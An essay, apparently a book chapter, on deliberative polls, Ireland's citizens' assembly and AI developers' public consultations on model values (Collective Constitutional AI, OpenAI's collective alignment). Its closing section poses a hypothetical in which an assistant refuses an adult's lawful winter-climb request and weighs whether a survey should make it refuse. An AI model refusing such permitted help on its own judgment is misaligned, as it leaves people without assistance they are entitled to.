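In September 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues brought 526 registered voters from around the United States to a hotel in Dallas for an event called America in One Room. All but three stayed to the end. Another 844 voters served as the control group. The participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, and rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor).

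On 26 of the proposals, Democrats and Republicans had started far apart, with a majority of each party on opposite sides and many people at 0 or 10. Some of the changes on these proposals were very large:

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
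| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

Compared with the control group, which hardly changed, the parties moved significantly closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals. Those 20 included the trade agreement, which both parties ended up supporting. Each party also rated the other more warmly, at about 34 degrees on a "feeling thermometer" instead of 20.

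People who had started at 0 or 10 moved toward the other side on all 26 proposals. Some would have moved without any discussion, since survey answers often vary by chance and an answer of 0 can only go up. But the gap between the two extremes shrank significantly more among the participants than in the control group, so chance does not explain the whole change.

The participants' reasons are better evidence of competence than agreement between the parties, because two people can meet halfway and both be wrong. Democrats turned against some of their own party's proposals because they worried about the national debt, or because a single national wage would ignore differences between regions. Party loyalty does not explain these shifts. The results suggest that ordinary voters can weigh arguments well when they have the opportunity, though nobody can judge most of their final answers right or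 wrong.

### What remained a year later

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups again. They combined each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but had risen back to 4.01 ten months later. After allowing for changes in the control group, the researchers found no clear lasting effect on policy opinions overall. The warmer feelings toward the other party had also largely faded.

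The participants' interest in politics lasted longer. Ten months later, they were more likely than the control group to know which party controlled each house of Congress and to think their own opinions were worth hearing. They also followed the 2020 campaign more closely.

The participants and the control group differed most strikingly in how they meant to vote. In October 2020 the participants favored Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, and the control group by 4. But the participants had been more liberal from the start. After adjusting for people's backgrounds and earlier views, the researchers estimated that opinion changes over the weekend had raised the chance of voting for Biden by about 2 percentage points, or about 6 among people with moderate views. Most of the gap probably came from who attended, or from effects the researchers did not trace.

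Fishkin and his colleagues do not think fading opinions undermine a consultation, since its purpose is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is reasonable if a government wants advice, but one that acts on the advice will later face voters who never heard the arguments and participants who may have gone back to their old views. Dewey, who wanted inquiry and discussion to be continuous, would not have expected one weekend to have a lasting effect.

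### Ireland's assembly and referendum

A *citizens' assembly* usually meets over several weekends and, unlike a deliberative poll, agrees on recommendations. Ireland's assembly considered the Eighth Amendment to the constitution. The amendment, which voters had approved in 1983, gave "the unborn" a right to life equal to the mother's and so banned abortion in nearly all cases. The assembly had 99 randomly selected members and a Supreme Court judge, Mary Laffoy, as its chair, according to the Irish Examiner's *Citizens Assembly makes historic call to legisltate for abortion*.

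The Journal's *Citizens' Assembly recommends abortion to be allowed without restrictions* reports that 87 percent of the members voted in April 2017 against keeping the amendment as it stood, and that 57 percent then chose to let parliament write the law rather than put the terms in the constitution.

The members also voted separately on each reason for an abortion. newDemocracy's *Citizens assembly abortion voting more nuanced than it first appeared* (2017) describes a ballot on which they could allow abortion for a given reason up to 12 weeks, up to 22 weeks or with no time limit. Ninety-three percent would allow it when a woman's life was at serious physical risk. Support was 78 percent for risks to her health and 72 percent for social and economic reasons, according to IBTimes UK's *Citizen's Assembly votes overwhelmingly to liberalise Ireland's abortion laws*. Parliament could therefore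 see which reasons the members accepted and up to what point in pregnancy, which a single yes-or-no vote would not have shown.

In the May 2018 referendum, repeal won by 66.4 percent to 33.6 percent on a turnout of 64 percent, according to The Irish Times' *Abortion referendum yes secures landslide victory*. The assembly had voted in the same direction by a wider margin, but its question was slightly different, and some of the 87 percent of members in its majority may have wanted only to soften the amendment. These totals cannot show whether deliberation changed the members' minds, because that would require a survey from before they met and a control group.

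Irish opinion had been changing for decades, so the assembly did not create the majority for repeal. *Analysis of the abortion (8th amendment) referendum, May 2018* (politicalreform.ie, 2018) puts the share of men voting against the amendment at 38 percent in 1983 and 66 percent in 2018. The Journal described the result as the culmination of many years of grassroots campaigning, and said that the major parties backed repeal only after the assembly and a parliamentary committee had done their work. The assembly may have helped mainly by showing politicians that a cross-section of ordinary people would go further than they themselves had dared.

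### Who comes, who talks and who writes the options

Organizers can invite people at random, but not everyone they invite will attend. The participants in Dallas and the control group came from the same national survey panel, yet the share with no education beyond high school was 11 percentage points lower among the participants. The shares of homeowners and white voters were also lower. People who will give up a weekend to talk about politics probably differ from those who will only fill in a questionnaire. This weakens the claim that the whole country would have changed in the same way, but not the evidence that the participants changed, since the researchers compared each person's answers before and after.

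Even a perfectly representative group may not have an equal discussion. The groups in Dallas had about 13 members and met for 90 minutes at a time, so an equal share would have been less than seven minutes each. If three confident people had talked for an hour in total, the other ten would have had three minutes each. Moderators can limit how much a few people dominate, but they cannot easily make up for differences in knowledge or practice at arguing.

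The organizers also decide which options people can choose from. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, point out that a deliberative poll relies on a fixed set of options. The topics in Dallas came largely from a survey of what the public wanted candidates to discuss, but the 47 proposals came from candidates and other policymakers. A participant who wanted a minimum wage of $12 could only rate a proposal for $15. Lippmann had made the same complaint about voting, where someone who thinks of an amendment while holding the ballot paper cannot add it.

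### AI as mediator and as participant

Language models could ease this problem, because they can work with opinions that people write in their own words. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues published a test of the "Habermas Machine," a system named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who studied how people reach understanding through discussion. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

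Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafts many statements that might express the group's common ground. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on what that member wrote. The system combines these predicted rankings like votes in an election and shows the group the top drafts. The members rank them, criticize the winner and receive revised versions, from which they choose again. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

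Participants endorsed the system's statements more than those of human mediators, and their groups were less divided afterwards. The researchers replicated the main findings with a representative sample of the British population. In its first draft, the system weighted majority and minority views in proportion to how many people held them, but after the critiques it gave the minority too much weight, perhaps because people who dislike a draft have more to say about it.

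However, members of a group may strongly endorse a statement without agreeing on what it means. Lippmann described how politicians unite people with phrases that each person interprets differently, and a system that selects statements for their predicted popularity might be very efficient at finding such phrases. If a group endorses the statement that "young people deserve a meaningful voice in decisions that affect them," one member may take this to mean voting at 16 and another a youth council with no power. Researchers could check for this by asking each member separately which policies the statement rules out.

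Members of these groups also wrote to a machine instead of talking to one another. Tessler and his colleagues treat live discussion as a separate task, which other software or human moderators could handle. The Habermas Machine might therefore help a group state its conclusions, but it is a poor test of what Dewey thought people gain from conversation.

AI systems do worse as participants. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, reviews 1,980 discussions, each among five AI agents, on 12 topics that human citizens' assemblies had considered. The agents were about as respectful as people and gave reasons about as well. To test whether they had also reasoned together, Flechtner compared how similarly each pair of participants rated the relevant considerations with how similarly they ranked the policies. If two people share nearly all their concerns but want opposite policies, at least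 one of them has probably not connected their concerns to their choice of policy. The group's score is 1 minus twice the average gap between the two similarities. A group can score well and still disagree about policy, as long as the disagreement reflects different concerns.

The AI groups improved only slightly on this measure, and mostly on practical rather than ethical questions. They began with about a third of the diversity of human assemblies. Human participants usually move closer together as they deliberate, but the AI agents moved further apart. Giving them different personas did not fix this. Flechtner concludes that AI can support human deliberation but should not replace the people deliberating. A developer that simulated a citizens' assembly to save money would get polite, well-argued transcripts that might hide how few points of view they contained.

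Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, would keep language models out of formal democratic decisions, though they think the models could help people find information and hold leaders to account. Revel and Pénigaud similarly want people to treat an AI summary of a group's views as a guide rather than a binding verdict.

### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont accepts that mini-publics can deliberate well but denies that this entitles them to make decisions for everyone else. Her argument, in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (Lafont, 2017), goes roughly like this:

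1. Before it deliberates, a random sample thinks much as the population does.
2. Deliberation changes the participants' views, which is the reason for holding it.
3. Afterwards, the sample no longer thinks as the population does.
4. So if its verdict deserves power, this must be because the verdict is better, and not because it is the people's own.
5. Asking everyone else to accept it therefore means asking them to defer, much as if the participants were experts.

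Lafont argues that an assembly's verdict doesn't show what the rest of us would think if we had taken part. Participants usually end up divided, so an outsider can't know which side she would have joined. In Ireland, 72 percent of the assembly's members would have allowed abortion for social and economic reasons, but those who would not had attended the same assembly. An outsider who read the evidence and made up her own mind would be trusting her own judgment rather than the assembly's.

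Fishkin replies that people need not defer blindly, because they can usually see why the participants changed their minds. In a 2011 deliberative poll in Japan, support for replacing the state pension system with individual investment funds fell from 69 percent to 29 percent once participants understood that they would bear the risk themselves. Fishkin argues that a government has to act on some view of what the public wants, and asks why it should prefer the one people held before deliberating.

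He is surely right that the second figure is better advice. That gives a Japanese worker who still wants her own fund a reason to reconsider, but it doesn't oblige her to accept the result. She does have reason to accept a law from a parliament she can vote out. In both Japan and Ireland, the mini-public only advised, and either an elected government or the voters decided. Lafont mainly objects to a proposal to let mini-publics decide without such approval, so the two disagree less about these cases than their arguments suggest.

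Lafont also sees a good use for mini-publics. A minority that says the majority is mistaken can easily sound like a sore loser. If most of a random sample of citizens comes to share the minority's view after hearing both sides, the minority has evidence that others should reconsider. The sample's conclusion then prompts wider debate rather than settling the question.

Fishkin also has a more ambitious proposal, which is for everyone to deliberate. He and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a national holiday, Deliberation Day, on which citizens would meet in small groups before an election. Stanford's online platform, which uses an automated moderator, has handled up to 1,000 people in 104 groups. If nearly everyone took part, hardly anyone would have to defer to others' judgment. But people would have to want to take part, and the Dallas event suggests that those with less education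 would be harder to attract.

### Dewey's public and the organizers' public

These experiments meet several of Dewey's conditions. Participants question experts without doing the experts' work, get the facts in a form they can use, and discuss them face to face. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* says that the organizers publish the briefing, so outsiders can check it for bias. The results support Dewey's belief that people's ordinary political behavior is a poor guide to what they can do.

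The events are usually too short to meet his other conditions, such as revising a policy after seeing its results. The participants in Dallas had no chance to see how a minimum wage increase made on their advice would affect a town, because nobody was bound to try it.

The larger omission is of people whom an issue affects. Dewey started with them when he defined the public, but organizers draw names from a list, such as the electoral roll, that may leave some of them out. The sample in Dallas contained no undocumented immigrants, because they can't register to vote, although several proposals were about whether they could stay in the country. Other people had to speak for them, including many participants who talked about undocumented relatives or friends, and opinion moved in the immigrants' favor.

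A random sample can also miss people who are on the list. Suppose a country of 50 million voters holds a deliberative poll with 500 participants on how mines should dispose of their waste. A village of 300 voters whose wells have been poisoned by that waste has roughly one chance in three hundred of having even one voter among the participants. The organizers could invite extra villagers, but only if they already knew about the wells. They can consult a public that has already identified itself, but can easily overlook one that hasn't yet done so, which Dewey called inchoate.

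Ireland came closer to Dewey's account because people had been campaigning against the amendment for years before the assembly met. *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly* (Carolan, 2017) makes clear that Parliament still set the assembly's agenda, but by then Parliament was responding to a public that had organized itself. The villagers would need something similar, perhaps a right to put a question to an assembly once enough of them had signed a petition.

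## How AI developers have consulted the public about values

Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies mostly advise governments. AI developers have run their own consultations online, with participants who never met. A company that trains a language model must decide how the model should respond when someone asks for a campaign speech or an opinion on abortion. Anthropic sets out its decisions in a document it calls a constitution, and OpenAI uses the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. Each company has asked about a thousand people for views that could shape such a document.

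### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked Americans to write rules for a chatbot. They built on Constitutional AI, an Anthropic training method in which a model compares possible responses and picks the one that better fits a written principle. The developers use those choices to train the final model, so people who write the principles can influence how it behaves.

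For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography. They could not match the sample by race because they relied on a survey company's tracking tools. They also turned away people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But AI will also affect the roughly two in five who had not.

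Participants used Polis, a website on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After 30 votes they could add statements for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 per person.

The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, because people in a trial without examples had been confused. Seven came from Anthropic's existing constitution. Others expressed differing views, such as putting the needs of marginalized communities first or opposing censorship even of offensive material. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything. Many AI agents can now send email, so a company that repeated the exercise would need a different reason to drop that statement.

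To choose among the 275, the researchers used a score called *group-aware consensus*. Software sorted the participants by their voting patterns into two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. A statement's score is the estimated share of the first group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the second. Suppose one group is exactly twice as large as the other, and compare two statements:

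| Statement | Agree in larger group | Agree in smaller group | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99% | 60% | 86% | 0.59 |
| Second | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

The two statements are equally popular, but only the second would have met the cut-off score of 0.723 for the public's constitution. The score protects a minority from rules that only the majority likes.

The researchers, rather than the public, set the cut-off for which statements to include. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95 ideas, so that training would work and the two documents would be comparable. Three of them then merged similar statements by hand and turned each into an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The researchers acknowledge that each of these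 choices could make the final principles a less faithful record of what people wanted.

On the median statement, one side led the other by 75 percentage points. Huang and colleagues conclude that participants tended to agree about how chatbots should behave. Some of the agreement probably comes from the wording, since few people would vote against a statement in favor of respect. Like the Habermas Machine, a method that selects the least divisive statements may favor phrases that people understand in different ways. People are more likely to disagree when two principles conflict, for example when an honest answer would hurt a grieving user. The researchers did not ask participants about such conflicts and left the model to resolve them.

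### How the resulting model differed

The researchers trained two versions of a model that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. The two documents shared about half their concepts. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

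The two models scored within half a percentage point of each other on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. People who tried both found no clear difference in helpfulness, but rated the model with Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless, a margin equivalent to winning about 53 of every 100 comparisons. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. The bias test uses questions that lack the information needed to answer them and checks whether the model falls back on a stereotype.

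On political questions, the public's model matched Americans' opinions slightly less well than the other model did, for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the public's principles on impartiality. If so, the people who wrote those principles did not want a chatbot that repeated their own politics, which a developer could not have learned from a survey of Americans' political opinions.

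The public's model was readier to answer controversial questions that evidence can settle. Asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. But two of the researchers had written such prompts to bring out differences, so the examples do not show how often the models differ in ordinary use. The public's model was also less biased, but the team had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution, so nobody can say which of the public's principles reduced the bias.

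### OpenAI's comparison of answers

OpenAI asked people to judge a chatbot's answers rather than write rules. In February 2025, its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said the company wanted much broader public input. In August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported the results of a study of about the same size.

The participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Each saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, such as whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. Each prompt came with four answers that AI models had written to reflect a range of opinions. Participants ranked the answers, explained their ranking, and rated criteria for a good answer, such as whether it cites evidence from real trials. They could also add their own criteria.

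The participants did not review the Model Spec itself. To compare their rankings with it, OpenAI's researchers gave the document to one of the company's models, GPT-5 Thinking, and had the model rank the same answers according to it. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

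The 80 percent agreement is hard to interpret because OpenAI had earlier trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, which it admits probably affected how the model read the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect what the model had learned about people's tastes rather than what the Spec requires. OpenAI could check this by having the model rank the answers without the Spec. If people still agreed with the model nearly 80 percent of the time, the original figure would be weak evidence about the Spec.

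### What OpenAI adopted, deferred and refused

OpenAI's researchers looked for proposals where the participants and the ranking model disagreed most. In one approach, an AI model analyzed the disagreements, suggested changes to the Spec and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked them against the participants' written reasons. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want a chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent.

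The proposals then went through the company's internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consulting firm's summary of the study, gives the outcome of three of them:

| Proposal | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is acceptable whatever the topic, party or politician | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Refused | Someone could use it to target individuals on a huge scale |
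| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI already favored it in principle but wanted more research and safeguards |

Under the adopted wording, the model may write an essay for anyone to read that praises a senator, but it should not write one that exploits a particular voter's distinctive traits to manipulate him.

OpenAI adopted the change that fitted an existing rule and refused the one that would have reversed its policy. LLMBase, an AI news site, concludes that companies can more readily adopt public input that matches their existing values. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that rank higher in its hierarchy of instructions.

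OpenAI's refusal does not show that it ignored what participants said. They judged one answer at a time, so someone who saw no harm in sending one voter a persuasive message was not asked about sending ten million. Messages on that scale would have what Dewey called indirect consequences, because they could change an election for people who never used the chatbot. OpenAI could have explained this problem to the participants and asked them to rank the answers again, but it did not. It also did not show them the final proposals, and it lists this as a limitation of the study.

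### The reasons behind the rankings

Lippmann complained that a vote shows which side people support but not why. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the reasons by publishing the criteria from OpenAI's study. Removing unclear and irrelevant entries left about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

Some of the criteria conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion requires the model to leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, while another requires it to explain the Islamic context. The researchers released a full set that keeps such disagreements and a short set with at most four compatible criteria for each prompt. They warn that the short set often reflects the dominant views among the participants. A developer that trained a model only on the short set would not see that some participants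 had disagreed with those views.

To test the criteria, the researchers used them to score new answers and asked 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before, to rank the answers. When two answers had different scores, an individual preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time. When the researchers averaged everyone's rankings, the scores matched the resulting order on about 75 percent of pairs. The criteria therefore describe the group better than they describe its typical member. This may be because members want different things, or because each person's ranking is partly random, as Jenke and King found with survey answers.

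### The companies' documents of 2026

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic used one of the public's principles from the 2023 experiment to train a model that it released. The rest went into a research model.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude, which the company treats as the "final authority" on what it wants Claude to be. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents the document as a full account of Anthropic's intentions and the reasons for them. *Claude's Constitution* credits many people inside and outside the company, as well as several Claude models. Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, describes himself as an Anthropic employee who helped write it. These credits don't show whether any of the 1,002 Americans' principles remain in the new constitution.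 A single sentence from a member of the public is also harder to fit into a long explanation than into a list of rules.

Anthropic has since heard from far more people, though it asked them different questions. In a study it published in March 2026, nearly 81,000 Claude users described how they use AI, what they hope for and what they fear. They lived in 159 countries, according to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026). Many wanted more time for life outside work, and one worker in Colombia was glad that AI had freed up time to cook with a parent instead of finishing tasks. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page says that the company uses its research on users to change Claude's behavior. But the study included only users who chose to answer, so it missed affected people who do not use Claude. The participants also described hopes and fears rather than proposing rules, so someone at Anthropic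 would have to work out rules from their answers.

In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI commits itself to the more general principle that humanity should control how AI behavior is shaped. The company's staff still control the document. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group drawn from many departments approves the final text. OpenAI also says there that many changes have come from public feedback, including "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs." The new wording on political content is the clearest case of a change that outsiders can trace to a consultation.

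In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimizing harm. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the change by saying that its models are becoming more capable and need to use judgment where their instructions run out. Knowing which answer people preferred about a campaign speech may now be less useful for revising the Spec, because a broad value like minimizing harm covers thousands of cases.

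### How much the participants could decide

The two consultations of about a thousand people compare as follows:

| Question | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's collective alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Which population did the company ask? | US adults familiar with generative AI | English readers in 19 countries |
| Did people have information or discussion? | Instructions and answers to common questions, but no discussion | Sample answers to compare, but no discussion |
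| Who wrote the agenda? | The researchers began it and participants added to it | OpenAI chose the prompts |
| Did the result bind anyone? | No | No |

Participants on Polis voted on one another's statements, but they could not ask what a statement meant or argue with it. In OpenAI's study, participants did not see the criteria that others had added. Both exercises were therefore closer to an ordinary survey than to a deliberative poll, and both research teams say future versions should give people more time to deliberate.

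Who sets the agenda affects what a company can learn. The Americans Anthropic consulted could raise subjects the company had not thought of, if those subjects passed moderation. OpenAI's researchers based their prompts on twelve principles already in the Model Spec, including fairness, empathy and expressing uncertainty. A participant who worried mainly about how chatbots affect marriages could therefore write a criterion for answering someone else's question, but could not ask one about marriage.

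Some critics dismiss projects that technology companies fund as "democracy-washing," a charge that Lazar and Manuali mention and set aside. An outsider can at least check how much power a company gave up. Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale for this, the Democracy Levels, which they modeled partly on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. The table applies it to a company that needs rules on how far its AI may try to persuade people:

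| Level | What the public's process does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing. The company writes the rules alone. |
| L1 | It makes recommendations, which the company interprets as it likes. |
| L2 | It writes the rules, and they take effect unless the company changes or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance. |
| L3 | It writes rules that the company cannot veto, as long as they are feasible. |
| L4 | It also starts automatically when a certain event occurs, such as plans to release a new model. |
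| L5 | It also decides when and how to hold such processes. |

Ovadya and colleagues describe Collective Constitutional AI as arguably a move from L0 to L1. The public's principles informed Anthropic, which decided afterwards what to do with them. The researchers had fixed their moderation criteria beforehand, but to reach L2, Anthropic would also have needed to set rules in advance for how to merge, reword, and accept or reject what people wrote.

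They do not grade OpenAI's study, but by their definitions it belongs at L1. OpenAI decided when to hold it and what to ask, its researchers and models turned rankings into proposed rules, and its reviewers could reject any of them. The participants never produced a rule that would take effect by default. Even so, their rankings led to changes in a document that guides the company's products, whereas most of the principles from the Americans' consultation, which was at the same level, stayed in a research model.

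A process can also reach a high level without being representative. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about individual posts, reaches L4 because Meta regularly has to accept its rulings, but the board was not designed to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess quality separately, asking, for instance, whether participants were informed, whether the company can legally bind itself, and whether outsiders can verify what happened. They do not recommend the highest level for everything, because a company could do harm by binding itself to a poorly made decision.

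OpenAI could have run its study at L2 by asking participants to vote on the exact wording of the political-content rules and announcing beforehand the grounds on which it would overrule them. It might still have refused to allow tailored political messages. But if it had listed mass targeting among those grounds, participants could have judged whether the refusal followed the company's own procedure.

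## Which account supports treating a population's views as authoritative

Suppose an adult asks an AI assistant to help plan a climb, alone and in winter, on a mountain where such climbs are lawful. The assistant could suggest a route, equipment and a day with good weather, or it could refuse because the climber might die. The developer asks a national sample of 2,000 people what the assistant should do, and 70 percent say it should refuse. The developer could treat their answer in four ways:

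- **As evidence of what hurts people.** Some of the 1,400 people who said "refuse" may have lost a relative on a mountain or carried an injured climber down one, so they may know of harms the developer has not considered.
- **As evidence of what is right.** If so many people think the assistant should refuse, the developer may have made a mistake in its own moral reasoning.
- **As a power to refuse.** People can block a rule the developer proposes, but cannot say what it should do instead.
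- **As a binding instruction.** The developer must make the assistant refuse, even if it still thinks the assistant should help.

A developer that uses people's answers only as evidence may set them aside once it has better evidence. Only a veto or an instruction makes people's views authoritative, because the developer has to respect it even when it has good reason to think they are mistaken. A veto gives people less power than an instruction does. A patient, for example, can refuse an operation but cannot order the surgeon to perform a different one. At L2 on the scale that Ovadya and colleagues proposed, the company can veto the public's rules. A public veto would reverse that arrangement.

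### The argument for a binding instruction

The case for obeying the 70 percent goes like this:

1. The population holds a view on the question.
2. It formed that view competently.
3. The people whom the developer asked are the ones with standing to decide.
4. So the developer should follow their view even when it disagrees.

Lippmann denies both that the population holds a collective view and that it formed that view competently. In a survey about winter climbing, one respondent may want to protect climbers while another resents paying for rescue helicopters, and few will know much about the sport. In *The Phantom Public*, Lippmann calls the public's opinion of what an imaginary John Smith should do "immaterial", since the public does not know Smith's motives and needs. He would presumably say the same about Smith's decision to climb a mountain.

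Lippmann's tests still give people a power to refuse. He says people may fairly condemn someone who breaks an established rule without asking the others concerned because he thinks he knows best. A developer that suddenly stopped helping climbers on the ground that its safety staff knew best would fail his test of assent. Lippmann admits that people have sometimes come to admire a government that imposed itself on them, but he still requires assent, because without it anyone could make up rules for everyone else. Under his test of inquiry, bystanders can also demand that the developer open to investigation its records of what happens to climbers who ask for help.

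Dewey accepts that a public can hold a view once it has organized. In *The Public and Its Problems*, he says that opinion which people form casually, or under the direction of someone who gains from a lie, is public "only in name," and that it does more harm the more people share it. He would treat the raw 70 percent as a sign of a problem that somebody should investigate. The same people's answers would deserve more authority once the respondents had seen accident records, questioned climbers and rescuers, and been able to revise the rule after seeing how it worked.

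A developer could keep its records secret and then dismiss the public's views as uninformed. But Dewey argued that nobody can tell how well people would judge until they have the facts, so the developer couldn't cite the ignorance it caused as proof that people are incapable. The developer would also fail Lippmann's test of inquiry, so the two accounts agree on this point.

Dewey would want a better channel than a survey, too. He lists business corporations among the groups that can affect so many outsiders that a public forms and tries to regulate them. In his theory a public acts through its officials, and a company's executives are not the public's officials. People could bind the company through a legislature, a regulator, or a process whose results it had promised beforehand to obey. A survey that the company pays for and can ignore doesn't give them that power, however well they answer.

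Competence requires less knowledge than Lippmann supposed. In *Democracy, Participation, and Information* (2019), Thomas Christiano argues that people often act sensibly without knowing the reasons for what they do, because they rely on doctors, mechanics and friends. A respondent who takes her opinion about climbing from an experienced rescuer may therefore hold a competent view. But she may also trust the wrong person, which is why Lippmann worried about press agents.

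Christiano also argues that disadvantaged people know what hurts them, since groups that gain the vote tend to see their interests advance. He cites the economic historian Gavin Wright on the American South, where Black people and poor whites lost educational and other public resources after states stopped Black citizens from voting in the late nineteenth century. They regained many of these resources fairly soon after the Voting Rights Act of 1965. But they gained through votes that politicians had to respect, so the example supports giving people power more than asking for their views.

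### Whether Lippmann's doubts reach questions of value

Someone could accept everything Lippmann says about the public's ignorance but reply that it concerns facts, not values. The computer scientist Iyad Rahwan argues roughly this in *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017). He agrees with Lippmann about policies that require expertise, but thinks Lippmann missed the public's role in shaping moral values. Experts can influence these values by supplying facts, such as the benefits of exercise, but can't dictate them. Rahwan adds that these values must influence how we measure the performance of experts and AI systems.

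Rahwan contrasts an airliner's autopilot with the software of a driverless car. A pilot can supervise the autopilot on everyone's behalf, because everyone aboard wants to land safely. A car that does more to protect its passengers may put pedestrians in greater danger, so somebody has to decide how much risk each group should bear. Rahwan notes that a regulator could end road accidents by banning cars. Engineers can estimate how many lives a lower speed limit would save, but not how much inconvenience saving them is worth.

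This is a good argument against leaving such choices to experts, but it does not show that a survey should make them. Rahwan says that social and evolutionary forces shape norms, but such forces have also produced norms of racial exclusion, so a norm's existence is not by itself a reason to obey it. Rahwan and his colleagues had collected more than 30 million decisions from an online survey about how driverless cars should act in dilemmas. He suggests that the findings could help regulators and carmakers understand why people might resist such cars, which treats the findings as evidence rather than as instructions.

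Christiano divides the work more precisely, with citizens defining the aims a society should pursue and legislators devising the means. Jason Brennan, a philosopher skeptical of democracy, quotes this proposal on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2017) and explains that citizens would have to become experts in sociology, economics and political science to choose the best means. Under a similar division, the public would say how to balance climbers' freedom against their safety, and the developer would work out how the assistant should behave.

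Lippmann gives a reason to doubt that values can be separated neatly from facts. He writes that "right or wrong in specific cases depends upon the perception of true or false", which is the point of his story about the professor who apologizes to a tree. For example, a respondent may say the assistant should refuse to advise climbers because she wants to keep them alive and believes refusing will do that. If climbers who can't get advice go anyway, her answer works against her aim.

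Lippmann also thought that people's aims conflict, and that these conflicts create most of the problems that reach the public. He wanted to relieve public opinion of any duty "to attempt justice or impose a moral precept." He had therefore considered and rejected a role for the public very like the one Rahwan describes.

If the developer asks about values and facts separately, as a pollster might with the village's waste pit, people often can't say how much they value something, because they don't know what they would have to give up for it. A man who says that safety should always come first may change his mind when he learns that the assistant would then refuse to help with motorcycles and horse riding. Citizens therefore need to hear what the means would involve and then reconsider the aims, instead of settling the aims once and leaving the rest to experts. Dewey similarly wanted people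 to revise policies in light of their results.

The conflict of aims is harder to resolve, because better information may not end it. Dewey expected people who knew the same facts to disagree honestly about policy. Still, the assistant has to respond somehow when the climber asks. If no aim is common to everyone, the developer's aim isn't either, so Lippmann's argument gives the developer no special right to choose.

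### What makes anyone boss

Even if the developer's safety staff understand the risks better than anyone else and think the assistant should help, it does not follow that they should decide. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2009) calls the inference from expertise to authority the *expert/boss fallacy* and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know best, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Estlund argues that if knowledge were enough, people who held the true religion would have the right to rule everyone who doubted it.

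Estlund thinks political authority needs a justification that people could accept from any "qualified" point of view. He disqualifies some views, such as the belief that one race has a right to rule another. In a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan in the online magazine Cato Unbound (2006), he applied this test to giving college graduates or economists more power. He thought the justification failed because some reasonable citizens could doubt that these people know best.

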